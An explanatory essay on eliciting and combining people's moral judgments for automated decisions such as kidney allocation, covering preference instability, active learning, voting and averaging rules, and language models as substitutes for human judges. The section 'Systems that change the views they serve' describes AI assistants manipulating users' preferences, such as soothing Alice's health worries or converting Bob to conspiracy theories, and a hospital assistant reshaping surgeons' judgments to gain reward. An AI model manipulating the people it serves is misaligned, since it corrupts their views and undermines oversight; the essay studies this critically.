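Suppose a researcher wants to know how many years of life a person would trade for one dependent, and expects the answer to be between 0 and 16. In each question, the person chooses between a patient with a dependent and a patient without one who would gain some extra years. It is more efficient to start with 8 extra years than with one, because most people would choose the patient with the dependent over one extra year, and the researcher would learn almost nothing. If the person still chooses the patient with the dependent at 8 years, the next question uses 12. Four questions are enough to narrow the range to a single year.

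But the efficient questions are those where the person finds the patients nearly equal, and the answers to these questions are the least stable. Boerstler and colleagues point out that any accurate model of someone's priorities has to rely on these cases. If a model were fitted only to easy cases, the answers would be reliable but would hardly restrict the weights.

In the example, ordinary wavering does limited harm. Suppose the person values a dependent at 7 years but, because 8 is a close call, chooses the patient with the dependent at the first question. The researcher then asks about 12, 10 and 9 years, the person chooses the extra years each time, and the researcher concludes that a dependent is worth 8 to 9 years, which is off by two years at most. A real change of mind does more harm. If the person values a dependent at 12 years at first but at 3 after the first question, the remaining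 answers will be the same. The researcher will again conclude 8 to 9 years, without asking any question that could reveal the new view.

Choosing each question based on earlier answers is called active learning. Real methods rule out values less abruptly than this, but they face the same difficulty. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) compared two such methods with random questions, using simulated people who answered up to 50 questions. The first method asks about the pair of options with the closest scores under the current model. The second, a Bayesian method, keeps track of many models that fit the answers so far and asks the question expected to give the most information about which is right.

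Both methods did better than random questions until the simulated people changed their priorities. With five features, the Bayesian method usually did better than random questions again within 10 to 20 questions of the change. With ten features and a drastic change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because their questions were based on priorities the person no longer held.

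The Bayesian method kept its advantage even with a lot of noise when a simulated person had fixed weights and made random errors in comparing the totals, but active learning brought almost no benefit when the weights varied from one question to the next. It also did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, when simulated people used if-then rules with few features but the researcher assumed a linear model.

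In these simulations, most people have linear priorities that change once, abruptly. The results show that active learning can fail in these ways, but not how often it would with real respondents. A hospital that wanted to use short surveys would first need to run a long one to find out which kind of instability its respondents have.

### What makes an answer change

People may change an answer because they have learned something. Someone who has never thought about kidney allocation may work out a view while answering, like the four interviewees who changed their minds about a feature within one conversation. Their first answers would then be the least representative. *Moral Change or Noise?* calls such changes legitimate because they come from better or further reasoning, and contrasts them with arbitrary changes caused by lapses of attention, tiredness or bias.

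Simplification is harder to classify. The people in the first two groups relied more on one feature as the sessions went on. They may have discovered what they really cared about, which would make the later answers the better guide, or they may have grown tired of comparing eight features sixty times and settled on a shortcut, which would make the earlier answers better. The team concludes that even choices collected over several sessions can't show which happened to a given individual.

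A better design could separate some of these causes. Tiredness should build up within a session and mostly disappear by the next one, whereas a considered change should last until the next day. Both kidney studies with twice-repeated pairs asked about the same pair twice in one day, so researchers could compare changes within a day with changes between days. Boredom with the whole exercise could still be mistaken for learning, because it could build up over two weeks.

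A model's accuracy over time also helps distinguish noise from lasting change. If a person's answers vary randomly around a fixed view, a model fitted to them will be as accurate a week later as the next day. In the group that was unstable on both measures, the error rate of the neural Bradley-Terry model rose with the number of questions since training, for three of the four sessions on which the team trained it. So at least some of these people had moved away from their earlier priorities, or had become more careless. The effect was small. For models trained on the first session, a tenfold increase in the number of questions added no more than about 3 percentage points to the error rate.

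Finally, something outside the person, such as the wording of a question, may change the answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four kinds of framing on the same people and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. Boerstler and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chan and colleagues, in which people's kidney decisions varied with the feedback they received and its source.

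Some evidence suggests that good reasons are not usually what changes people's moral judgments. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), an earlier student project, compared how stable people's answers were on sacrificial dilemmas and on two questionnaires about moral values. All three were about equally stable, and people's reasons did not easily explain the changes. People can learn without being able to say what they learned, but this result makes it risky to assume that a newer answer is wiser.

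### The earlier view, the later view or neither

Suppose a surgeon's early answers count heavily against patients who used to drink, while his later answers ignore drinking altogether. If he has come to see alcohol dependence as an illness, the system should follow his later view. If he has stopped reading the line about drinking, it should follow his earlier one. An average would give drinking about half its original weight, which he never thought right. Averaging makes sense only if his answers vary around one view he holds throughout.

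The system could also follow the surgeon's values, which may be more stable than his verdicts. Keswani and colleagues, in the active-learning paper, cite research suggesting that people's values tend to be stable even when they apply them inconsistently. The surgeon may always have believed, for example, that patients should not suffer for being ill. But a system given only this value would still have to decide how many life-years it is worth in each case, which the survey was meant to determine.

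A person who wavers may also be indifferent, as the coin flips in the indecision studies suggest. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters, because the two patients are not indifferent to it.

A natural test is to show the surgeon both sets of answers and ask which he stands by. He knows more about his reasons than a researcher can infer from his choices. However, he answers with the views he has now, and if an improper influence changed them, it may also have changed his opinion of that influence.

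### Systems that change the views they serve

This difficulty is worst when the influence comes from the system itself. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to order fast food. If developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may do best by soothing her health worries until she eats badly without guilt. She would then be content and approve of what happened, even though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

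Carroll and colleagues model such cases by giving a person a different scoring function for each state of mind. In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes this at first and loses 100 points, but it turns him into someone who gains 100 points each time he sees more. A system that maximises his total satisfaction, as he feels it at each step, will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead. A system that always follows his first view would not convert him, but if he started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one and pull him back if he began to doubt.

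An assistant that follows a person's first view can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for what such a system should aim at and find a flaw in each:

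| What the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | It can gain by changing the view, as with Bob |
| The person's final view | Any influence that ends in approval counts as success |
| The person's initial view | It can prevent a change for the better, or harm someone like Derek |
| The views the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping the person improve on them |
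| The view at each moment, without altering how views develop | Often the only permitted course is to do nothing |
| Only the view at the next step | It ignores later harm, as clickbait does |
| One view singled out as correct | Somebody has to say which one |
| Every view the person could come to hold, compared with doing nothing | Often no action passes |

The examples are deliberately simple, and they show that each rule can fail but not how often it does. Carroll and colleagues also note that the same numbers can fit quite different stories. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with something worthwhile that Bob resists at first, the influence would look welcome. The pattern of a person's preferences over time therefore can't establish whether a change was legitimate, so somebody has to judge how the change came about.

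A kidney stand-in that only predicts choices is not rewarded for changing anyone's mind. If a hospital instead trained its assistant to maximise how often surgeons accept its advice over the long run, the assistant could earn more reward by making their judgments simpler and easier to predict. Even without such a reward, a surgeon who sees the model's recommendation every night may gradually come to agree with it. If the hospital then retrains the model on his recent decisions, the model will partly be learning from its own earlier output, and its accuracy will seem to improve.

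Regular retraining would not reveal this. Carroll and colleagues observe that a person whose view has become locked in may sincerely ask to keep it. A hospital could get a cleaner comparison by asking some surgeons for their judgment before they see the recommendation, and by having others work without the assistant for a time. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously hopeful that acceptable compromises exist, because people help friends whose wishes change even though they have no theory of which wishes count.

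### Testing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to ask each question more than once and keep the majority answer. If a person gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time, asking once records a different answer 14 per cent of the time. Three independent askings reduce that error to about 5 per cent, and five reduce it to about 2 per cent. Repeated asking doesn't raise the limit on how often a model can match the person's answer on a given day, because the person will still depart from their usual answer 14 per cent of the time, but it makes the model more likely to start from the usual answer.

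Repeating a question helps least when people's answers vary most. If someone gives their usual answer only 60 per cent of the time, asking three times reduces the error from 40 to 35 per cent. Many participants also do not finish such long studies. Only 29 of the 82 people recruited for Study Two answered all 600 questions, and 132 of the 1,227 in the later study completed all five sessions. Those who stayed may be more patient, and perhaps more consistent, than those who left. Researchers could ask fewer questions by repeating only the close pairs, since almost nobody wavers on the easy ones.

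Another remedy is to give recent answers more weight, or to discard the first few as practice. This suits people who are learning, but it throws away the most careful answers from people who are getting tired and leaves less useful data from people who merely waver. It would also speed up any drift towards the system's own recommendations.

Noise-tolerant training instead treats answers that don't fit the general pattern as probable mistakes and limits their influence on the model. This works for slips and lapses of attention. But suppose a surgeon has given 300 answers under his old view and 30 since he changed his mind. The method may discount the 30 answers that reflect his current view because they don't fit the pattern. Both *Moral Change or Noise?* and the active-learning paper warn that choosing between such methods requires knowing in advance why people's answers change.

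Of the remedies here, only asking people for their reasons could show whether a changed answer was deliberate or noise. If the surgeon explains that he no longer blames patients for drinking, the change is deliberate. If he can't say why his two answers differ, it was probably noise. However, when participants who completed all five sessions of the later study rated how much each feature had influenced them, the ratings matched the choices least well among those with the most stable answers. These people probably named more features than they used. A respondent could also invent a reason for a slip.

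Asking for reasons is therefore most useful when the questions are also repeated. Researchers could repeat the close pairs, show people their conflicting answers, and let them choose one or say they consider the patients equal. *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests pointing out such inconsistencies to people who keep weighing many features. A surgeon could resolve his conflicting answers during the day, with time to think, but he would be making new judgments as well as supplying data about old ones.

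He would also have to repeat this from time to time, and there is little evidence on how often. The kidney studies followed people for two weeks at most, while some of the patients described in those studies had been waiting seven years or more.

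## Combining many people's judgments into one decision

Even if each person's views never changed, a hospital would still have to combine many people's views into a single choice of patient. Researchers can pool everyone's answers, have a model of each person vote on each case, or average the weights of those models. These methods give similar results when people largely agree, so the choice between them matters mainly for disputed cases.

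### A car that consults 1.3 million models

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) is the largest attempt to automate such a group decision. It used 18,254,285 comparisons that 1,303,778 people made on the Moral Machine, where participants chose whom a driverless car should harm. It described each outcome by 23 features: the number of victims of each of 20 kinds of character (including pregnant women and dogs), the total number of victims, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally.

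"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" fits a linear model to each person's answers, using a formula closely related to Bradley-Terry. It then averages the weights from all 1.3 million models, because a car about to crash has no time to run each one. If the car has no safe way out and the law doesn't determine what it should do, it scores each possible outcome with the averaged weights and chooses the one with the highest score.

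The "voting" in the paper's title comes at this last step. The averaged model gives a probability to every ranking of the outcomes, and Noothigattu and colleagues treat those probabilities as the vote shares of an imaginary electorate. They prove that many common voting rules, including Borda and Copeland, would accept the outcome with the highest averaged score. The choice among these rules is therefore unimportant for the imaginary electorate, but the proof doesn't show that the real participants would elect the same outcome, because averaging has already merged their views. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the theorem to other definitions of a better outcome, and warns that people should not be able to gain by lying or voting several times.

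Nobody knows how the 1.3 million participants would have voted on new dilemmas, so Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a Borda vote among the personal models, using 3,000 test dilemmas. The two methods chose the same outcome in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1 per cent of those with ten. With two outcomes, a Borda vote is a majority vote, so the averaged model differed from the majority of personal models in fewer than 2 per cent of those dilemmas.

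This test assumes that the personal models are accurate, although each was fitted to only about 14 answers. In a simulation with 20 voters, the models picked the correct group winner 84.3 per cent of the time when each was fitted to 30 answers, and 92.4 per cent when each was fitted to 100. Noothigattu and colleagues cite later work by Kim and colleagues, who improved the predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. With so few answers per person, however, that assumption pulls the models of unusual people towards the average.

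Min Kyung Lee and colleagues applied the approach on a smaller scale in WeBuildAI (2019), working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which of hundreds of organisations, such as food pantries, receives each donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted roughly 90 per cent of their choices, according to Noothigattu and colleagues. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton report in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) that WeBuildAI combined these preferences by Borda count. Its voters knew far more about the decisions than visitors to a website do, but the system still needed a rule for resolving their disagreements.

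### What averaging hides

Suppose a hospital asks 100 people how to allocate kidneys. Sixty put years of life gained first, and forty put waiting time first. They all agree when one patient is ahead on both, so consider 1,000 allocations in which one patient would gain more years of life and the other has waited longer.

| How the hospital combines the views | Allocations that follow the 60 | Allocations that follow the 40 |
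|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each case | 1,000 | 0 |
| Averaged weights | about 626 | about 374 |
| One person's model, drawn at random for each case | about 600 | about 400 |

Under majority rule, the vote is 60 to 40 in all thousand decisions, so the 40 never get their way, even though each of them has the same vote as everyone else. In ordinary politics, people who lose on one issue may win on another, but here the issue is always the same. If the patients differed in more ways, people would divide differently from one decision to the next, and fewer would lose every time.

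The figure for averaging comes from a geometric argument by Feffer and colleagues. They treat each camp's weights as an arrow. In the example, the arrow for the 60 points along the life-years axis and the arrow for the 40 points along the waiting axis, at a right angle to it. The average of all hundred arrows lies 33.7 degrees from the majority's. If the differences between patients are equally likely to point in any direction, then

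minority's share of disputes = (angle from majority to average) / (angle from majority to minority)

which is 33.7 / 90, or 37.4 per cent. Pooling all the answers in one Bradley-Terry model gives the same share under the same assumption.

Feffer and colleagues show that the minority gets less than its proportional share, even when everyone is honest, and that the shortfall grows as the camps' views diverge. If the two arrows were 150 degrees apart, the 40 would win only about a quarter of disputes. The arrows could be that far apart only if the camps disagreed about whether some fact counts for or against a patient.

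Their analysis gives every arrow the same length, but the weights that Noothigattu and colleagues averaged also reflect how consistently each person answers. If the 40 answered more consistently, so that their weights were twice as large, they would win 59 per cent of the disputes. Averaging raw weights therefore gives more influence to people who answer more consistently, though nobody may have decided that it should.

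People can also gain by misreporting their priorities. Suppose everyone states their weights directly, and the 60 claim that a long wait should count against a patient. They report 0.75 for life-years and −0.67 for waiting, while the 40 honestly report 0 and 1. The waiting weights cancel out (0.6 × −0.67 + 0.4 × 1 is about zero), so the averaged model depends only on life-years and the 40 lose all 1,000 cases. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever neither camp could gain by changing its report. If the camps have almost opposite priorities and are almost equal in size, at least one of them can always gain by changing its report.

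They argue that the 60 would need to know only the size of each camp and the direction of the average, and would not need to conspire. Respondents to a large anonymous survey rarely know either, and they compare options instead of stating weights. A panel of a few dozen people with a stake in the result, like the food charity's, would have more opportunity and more reason to exaggerate.

Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't help the minority. With two camps, the median is the majority's weight, so the 40 people in the minority lose every time, even if everyone is honest.

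As a proportional remedy, Feffer and colleagues consider drawing one person at random and following that person's model. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report counts only if they are drawn, and then it alone decides the case. The 40 would have a 40 per cent chance of winning each dispute, and in 1,000 cases they would usually win between 370 and 430. The hospital would have to draw again for each kidney, since a single draw would give all 1,000 cases to one camp.

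Economists have called this method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. Like any lottery, it could also decide identical cases differently. It also gives every view influence in proportion to its support, however bad the view is. If 10 per cent of people would refuse kidneys to an ethnic minority, their view would decide about a tenth of the cases where it mattered, unless the hospital had already excluded ethnicity from the features.

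### A unanimous preference that the model reverses

A group model can even contradict a judgment that everyone shares. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests models against two conditions from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires the group to rank one option above another if every person does. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a ranking the model can produce agrees with the majority on every pair of options, the group ranking must be that one. The paper proves that fitting a linear model by the Bradley-Terry method, or by any of a wide family of similar methods, can violate both conditions.

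An invented case with four patients shows how:

| Patient | Life-years gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 |
| B | 19 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 10 |
| D | 5 | 10.5 |

The 60 rank the patients by life-years and break ties by waiting time, giving the order A, B, D, C. The 40 rank them by waiting time, giving D, C, B, A. All hundred prefer D to C, because D would gain as many life-years and has waited longer. A researcher asks everyone about all six pairs and fits a linear Bradley-Terry model to the answers. The best-fitting weights are about 0.023 per life-year and −0.014 per year waited. The model therefore counts waiting against a patient, though nobody thinks it should, and ranks C above D.

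This happens because A beats B by 60 votes to 40 with a lead of one life-year, and beats C by the same margin with a lead of fifteen life-years. In a linear model, a larger lead should win more votes. The only other difference that could explain A's clear win over B is B's longer wait, so the fitted model counts a long wait against a patient. The model gives C a 50.2 per cent chance of being preferred to D. Although that is almost an even chance, a system that always chooses the patient with the higher score would give the kidney to C every time.

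A Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for each patient would rank D above C, but it couldn't score a patient who was not in the survey. A researcher who noticed the negative weight could also forbid it, but the best permitted weight would then be zero, which would leave C and D tied. This kind of inspection is feasible with two features but much harder with the models that developers train to rank chatbot answers, which are Ge and colleagues' main subject.

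Ge and colleagues' remedy fills the ranking one place at a time. Each place goes to the option that wins the most majority contests, provided a linear model can put it there without contradicting a unanimous preference. In the example this gives A, B, D, C, which respects the unanimous preference for D but is also the ranking of the 60. Pairwise majority consistency thus requires the outcome that Feffer and colleagues object to. A hospital that adopts this requirement can't also promise the minority that it will win a share of the disputes.

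More flexible formulas don't remove the problem. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) report in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that Hollender and Kraiczy found the same failures with polynomial scores, which can fit curves that linear ones can't. They also found an error in Ge and colleagues' proof, but say it can be corrected without changing the result. Their method for training a linear model reduced violations by only 16 per cent compared with Bradley-Terry on one set of real judgments.

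### Choices that no formula settles

Seth Baum argues in *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (2020) that anyone who builds AI on society's moral views must decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik agree in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025), and add that aggregating people's views moves the moral choices elsewhere, often to places where they are hard to see.

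Deciding whose views count can settle every dispute in advance. Suppose the public favours life-years by 60 to 40, while people on the waiting list favour waiting time by 70 to 30. Under majority rule, a hospital that surveys the public gives all 1,000 disputed kidneys to the patients who would live longest, while one that surveys waiting patients gives them all to those who have waited longest. Patients have the most to lose, but the public supplies the organs and much of the money. A survey can't settle which group should count, because someone would first have to choose whom to survey.

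The method of measurement also matters. On social status, Moral Machine users' slider settings contradicted their choices. Depending on the rule for combining views, the 40 get 0, 374 or 400 of the disputed kidneys, even though their opinions stay the same. A committee can reasonably make these choices if it does so openly and takes responsibility for them. Baum and Slavkovik warn that an engineer may instead make them by picking a standard formula, and that the result may then be mistaken for what the public wants.

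How a hospital should handle a disagreement also depends on how it understands the disagreement. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) distinguishes moral, compromise and epistemic solutions. A moral solution applies a theory or principle, such as saving the most years of life, and largely ignores how opinions are divided. A compromise solution aims for a fair settlement between the opposing sides, for example by voting. An epistemic solution treats people's judgments as evidence of what is morally right.

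The epistemic solution can favour the minority view. Suppose the hospital reads the split as a 60 per cent chance that life-years should come first and a 40 per cent chance that waiting time should. Suppose it also considers wrongly passing over someone who has waited years twice as bad as wrongly giving up extra life-years. Choosing by life-years then has an expected moral loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and choosing by waiting time has an expected moral loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The hospital would therefore choose by waiting time in all 1,000 cases, as the 40 prefer.

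Robinson considers moral solutions the weakest because they either impose a theory that people dispute or depend on an agreement that may not exist. She does not choose between the other two in general, but proposes that designers take whichever approach carries the least risk of serious moral error in each case. This is sensible, but people also disagree about which errors are serious. In the example, the factor of two, which came from the hospital, determined the result.

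### Do errors cancel in a crowd?

Advocates of aggregation often reply that mistakes cancel out. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that Moral Machine users may have been poorly informed or hasty, but believe much of this noise disappears when the system combines their models. They also quote Conitzer and colleagues' suggestion that a combined view may be morally better than any individual's because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" cancel out.

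The mathematical case for combining judgments rests on the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and that each member is more likely than not to be right and makes errors independently of the others. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single member, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

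The theorem also implies that when each member is wrong more often than right, a larger group is less likely to reach the right answer. If each member is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time. A prejudice that most people share therefore becomes more likely to prevail as the group grows. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) gives the example of hostility to Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. The paper contrasts moral questions with Francis Galton's contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close. Nobody can check a moral judgment the way Galton could check the guesses against the ox's actual weight. Robinson also doubts that a vote would find the correct moral theory, since a vote on physics would produce only "folk physics".

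People's errors are not independent when everyone lacks the same fact. Suppose 70 per cent of the cases in a survey include everything relevant, and each person judges these correctly three times in four. The other 30 per cent leave out a dependent's age, so most people wrongly picture a small child and each person is right only three times in ten. Overall, one person is right about 62 per cent of the time. The majority of a very large group is almost always right when the description is complete and almost always wrong when the age is missing, so it is right about 70 per cent of the time. Surveying more people can't raise that figure, but it could rise if the descriptions included the dependent's age.

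Some errors, such as slips and wavering around a settled view, cancel out in a large sample. The claim by Noothigattu and colleagues is plausible when haste causes errors of this kind, but much less plausible for poor information, which tends to push many people in the same direction. Even a good estimate of average opinion doesn't show that the opinion is right unless the conditions of the jury theorem also hold.

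### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly could correct shared ignorance before anyone votes. Organisers usually choose the members by lot so that they resemble the public, and the members hear evidence, question experts and argue with one another. Ireland held one on abortion before its 2018 referendum. Feffer and colleagues cite work by Landemore and Page and by Pierson suggesting that discussion and voting together can lead to better outcomes than voting alone.

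Discussion can change moral views quickly, as it did for some of the kidney interviewees. But good arguments may not explain all of the change in a group, since people in Chen and colleagues' study also shifted when they saw only how many others agreed with them. If members of an assembly simply follow one another, their votes are no longer independent, and the jury theorem is no reason to trust the majority. An assembly can limit this by having members exchange reasons before anyone counts votes, and by using secret ballots.

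Robinson expects deliberation to produce some consensus and better-informed people, but considers it only a first step because disagreement will often remain. If an assembly began split 60 to 40 and ended at 55 to 45, majority rule would still give the smaller group none of the disputed kidneys. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) discuss proposals to derive principles for AI from fair deliberation, and argue that the organisers must still decide who takes part and how to combine the participants' conclusions. Organisers also choose the experts and write the briefing, so they can introduce one shared bias while removing another.

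Chance can also affect an assembly's decision. If the public favours life-years over waiting time by 52% to 48%, an assembly of 100 people drawn at random will start with a majority for waiting time about three times in ten. A larger assembly would be more representative, but each member would have less time to speak.

The main advantage of an assembly is that its members can change the question. Respondents to a pairwise survey can say only which of two patients should get the kidney, so a voting rule can only pick one camp's answer. Assembly members can discuss the problem and propose a policy that neither camp would have chosen alone, such as reserving two kidneys in five for those who have waited longest, or letting waiting time decide whenever the difference in life-years is small. They can also explain to the losing side why they rejected its view. A computer could then apply the policy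 at any hour without predicting anyone's judgment, though the assembly would have to meet again if a case arose that the policy did not cover.

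## Language models as substitutes for human judges

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can respond to any case described in words. A hospital could type in two patients' histories and ask which patient most people would choose. By contrast, a written policy covers only the cases its authors foresaw, and a linear model covers only the features in its survey.

Developers can use a language model as a substitute for human judges in two ways. They can prompt an existing model, which has already been trained on a vast amount of text in which people argue about right and wrong, or they can train it further on written verdicts, which is called fine-tuning. Neither method requires a fixed list of features or a formula for adding them up. The description of a case can state that a dependent is a toddler, and the model does not have to give each patient a single score,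 so in principle it could follow the five-year rule that no score can reproduce.

With a prompted language model, the hospital also loses the linear model's readable weights, which it could trace to the people whose answers produced them. Nobody can say exactly whose judgments the language model's answers reflect.

### Delphi

In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model they fine-tuned on 1.7 million moral judgments. Users typed in an action and got a verdict. Killing a bear was "wrong", killing a bear to please your child was "bad", and killing a bear to save your child was "okay". Jiang and colleagues reported that people who checked Delphi's answers accepted 92.1 per cent of them, compared with 52.3 per cent for GPT-3, a much larger model without this training.

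*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) traces the judgments to five earlier datasets. Three draw wholly or largely on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal dispute. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk supplied the verdicts, and in the datasets that include demographic information, these workers were overwhelmingly white and American. Talat and colleagues point out that even a model that fit the verdicts perfectly would only reproduce what a poll of those workers would have found at the time.

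Some of Delphi's verdicts were not moral judgments. It labelled drinking soy milk "bad" if you are allergic to soy, which is health advice. It answered "you shouldn't" about coffee for both Mormons and pregnant women, although the first is a religious rule and the second a medical caution. A model used in place of human judges for kidney decisions could easily mix up moral and non-moral reasons in the same way. Much of what people write about heavy drinking warns that it is unhealthy, and a model trained on such text might count drinking against a patient as if the warnings were blame.

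The main objection concerns what Delphi did with disagreement. Developers train such a model by penalising it for each recorded judgment j about a situation s to which it gave a low probability:

penalty = −log p(j | s)

Suppose 55 of 100 crowd workers call an act wrong and 45 call it okay. The total training penalty is lowest when the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.55, so a well-trained model contains an estimate of how people are split. But if the system shows users only the most likely verdict, they see "it's wrong", and the verdict always goes against the other 45, as it would under majority rule.

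Jiang and colleagues called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it described what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that an answer such as "it's wrong" tells the user what to do, even if the model is labelled descriptive. They also argue that an average of judgments is not a moral judgment. Societies came to condemn slavery because some people disputed what most others accepted, and a model trained on the earlier opinions would have repeated them.

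This objection holds against anyone who treats Delphi's output as a verdict on what is right. It is weaker against a hospital that wants to know what the public thinks, provided the screen displays something like "about 55 per cent of American crowd workers would call this wrong". But that label makes no difference to the patient if the system then acts on the figure without consulting anyone.

The Delphi team later narrowed its claim, describing the system in *Investigating Machine Moral Judgement Through the Delphi Experiment* (2025) as a predictor of US participants' moral judgments. The team reports that Delphi handled new situations better than off-the-shelf language models, but acknowledges that it had limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. It also suggests combining Delphi with explicit moral principles, an idea taken from the philosopher John Rawls. The narrower claim makes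 clear whose judgments Delphi was predicting, but not what a system should do when those people disagree.

### High correlation, poor agreement

Later models seemed to need no special training. In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (2023), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. This result seemed to suggest that a researcher could ask the model instead of paying for a survey.

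But correlation measures only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. In this invented example, people and a model rate four practices from −4, completely wrong, to 4, completely right:

| Practice | People's average | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the kidney to the surgeon's friend | −3 | 1 |
| Letting a patient pay to move up the list | −2 | 2 |
| Passing over a patient who used to drink | −1 | 3 |
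| Drawing lots between similar patients | 0 | 4 |

The model's rating is always four points higher than the human rating, so the correlation is exactly 1. But every rating is wrong, and the model gives approving ratings to three practices that people condemn. The average distance between the two columns shows the problem, because it is 4 points on a scale that spans only 8.

A constant error in a model's ratings is harmless if a hospital only needs to know which of two options people rate higher, but it can give the wrong answer if the hospital needs to know whether people would accept a practice at all. If the model rates everything four points too high, researchers could subtract four points, but they would have to ask people first to learn the size of the error.

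In a 2025 paper, *ChatGPT Does Not Replicate Human Moral Judgments*, Matthew Grizzard and colleagues argue that researchers who want to replace human participants have to measure agreement as well as correlation. The choice of scenarios can also inflate a correlation. If a set runs from murder to returning a lost wallet, any model that separates the extremes will score well, even if it orders the close cases badly. And a correlation with average ratings can't show whether a model would distinguish a group of people who are undecided from a group who disagree with each other.

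In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Sarah Schröder and colleagues made small changes to the wording of scenarios that greatly changed their meaning. People's responses to the reworded scenarios differed notably from those of the language models, even Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The models also gave very different answers from one another. Schröder and colleagues conclude that researchers should check a model against human answers for every new use.

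Models can also change a verdict when they shouldn't. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier team could reverse models' moral verdicts by rewording a case without altering its moral content. Researchers can easily miss both faults if they test only on published scenarios, because the models' training data may have included those scenarios and people's reactions to them.

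### The kidney test

Dickerson and colleagues compared language models with people on kidney allocation. Their first experiment used 14 pairs of patients from McElfresh and colleagues' study of indecision. In nine pairs the patients differed in only one of three features (age, drinking or number of dependents), and in the other five they differed in two or three. The team gave the pairs to eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and later to a ninth, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each model on all 14 pairs 60 times.

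When the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models generally chose as most people did, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. When they differed only in dependents, most people favoured the patient with more, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the patient with fewer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. The models also disagreed with one another when the patients differed in more than one way. The table shows two such pairs. In the first, a 32-year-old with two dependents competes with an 18-year-old with none. In the second, both patients are 32. One has one dependent and had one drink a day, and the other has two dependents and had two drinks a day.

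| Model | Chose the 32-year-old parent over the 18-year-old | Chose one dependent and one drink over two of each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20% | 98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97% | 18% |

A hospital that switched from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.0 Flash would go from always choosing the 18-year-old to almost always choosing the parent, although no member of the public had changed their mind.

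Most of these percentages are close to 0 or 100. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3 per cent of people's answers went against the majority. Each of the eight original models departed from its own most frequent choice in between 0.2 and 6.3 per cent of its answers. These figures measure variety, not accuracy, since a model can give the same unpopular answer every time. They suggest that running one model 60 times is more like asking one very decided person 60 times than asking 60 people. Using the runs as an opinion poll would therefore understate how much the public disagrees.

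The models' answers also depended on details that should be irrelevant. When the team described patient B before patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in 5 of the 14 pairs. When they shuffled the questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its preference in 6. Nearly all such reversals involved pairs with different numbers of dependents, a feature the models already treated erratically. GPT-4o changed its choice in one pair under each variation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest model in the study, changed none of its choices.

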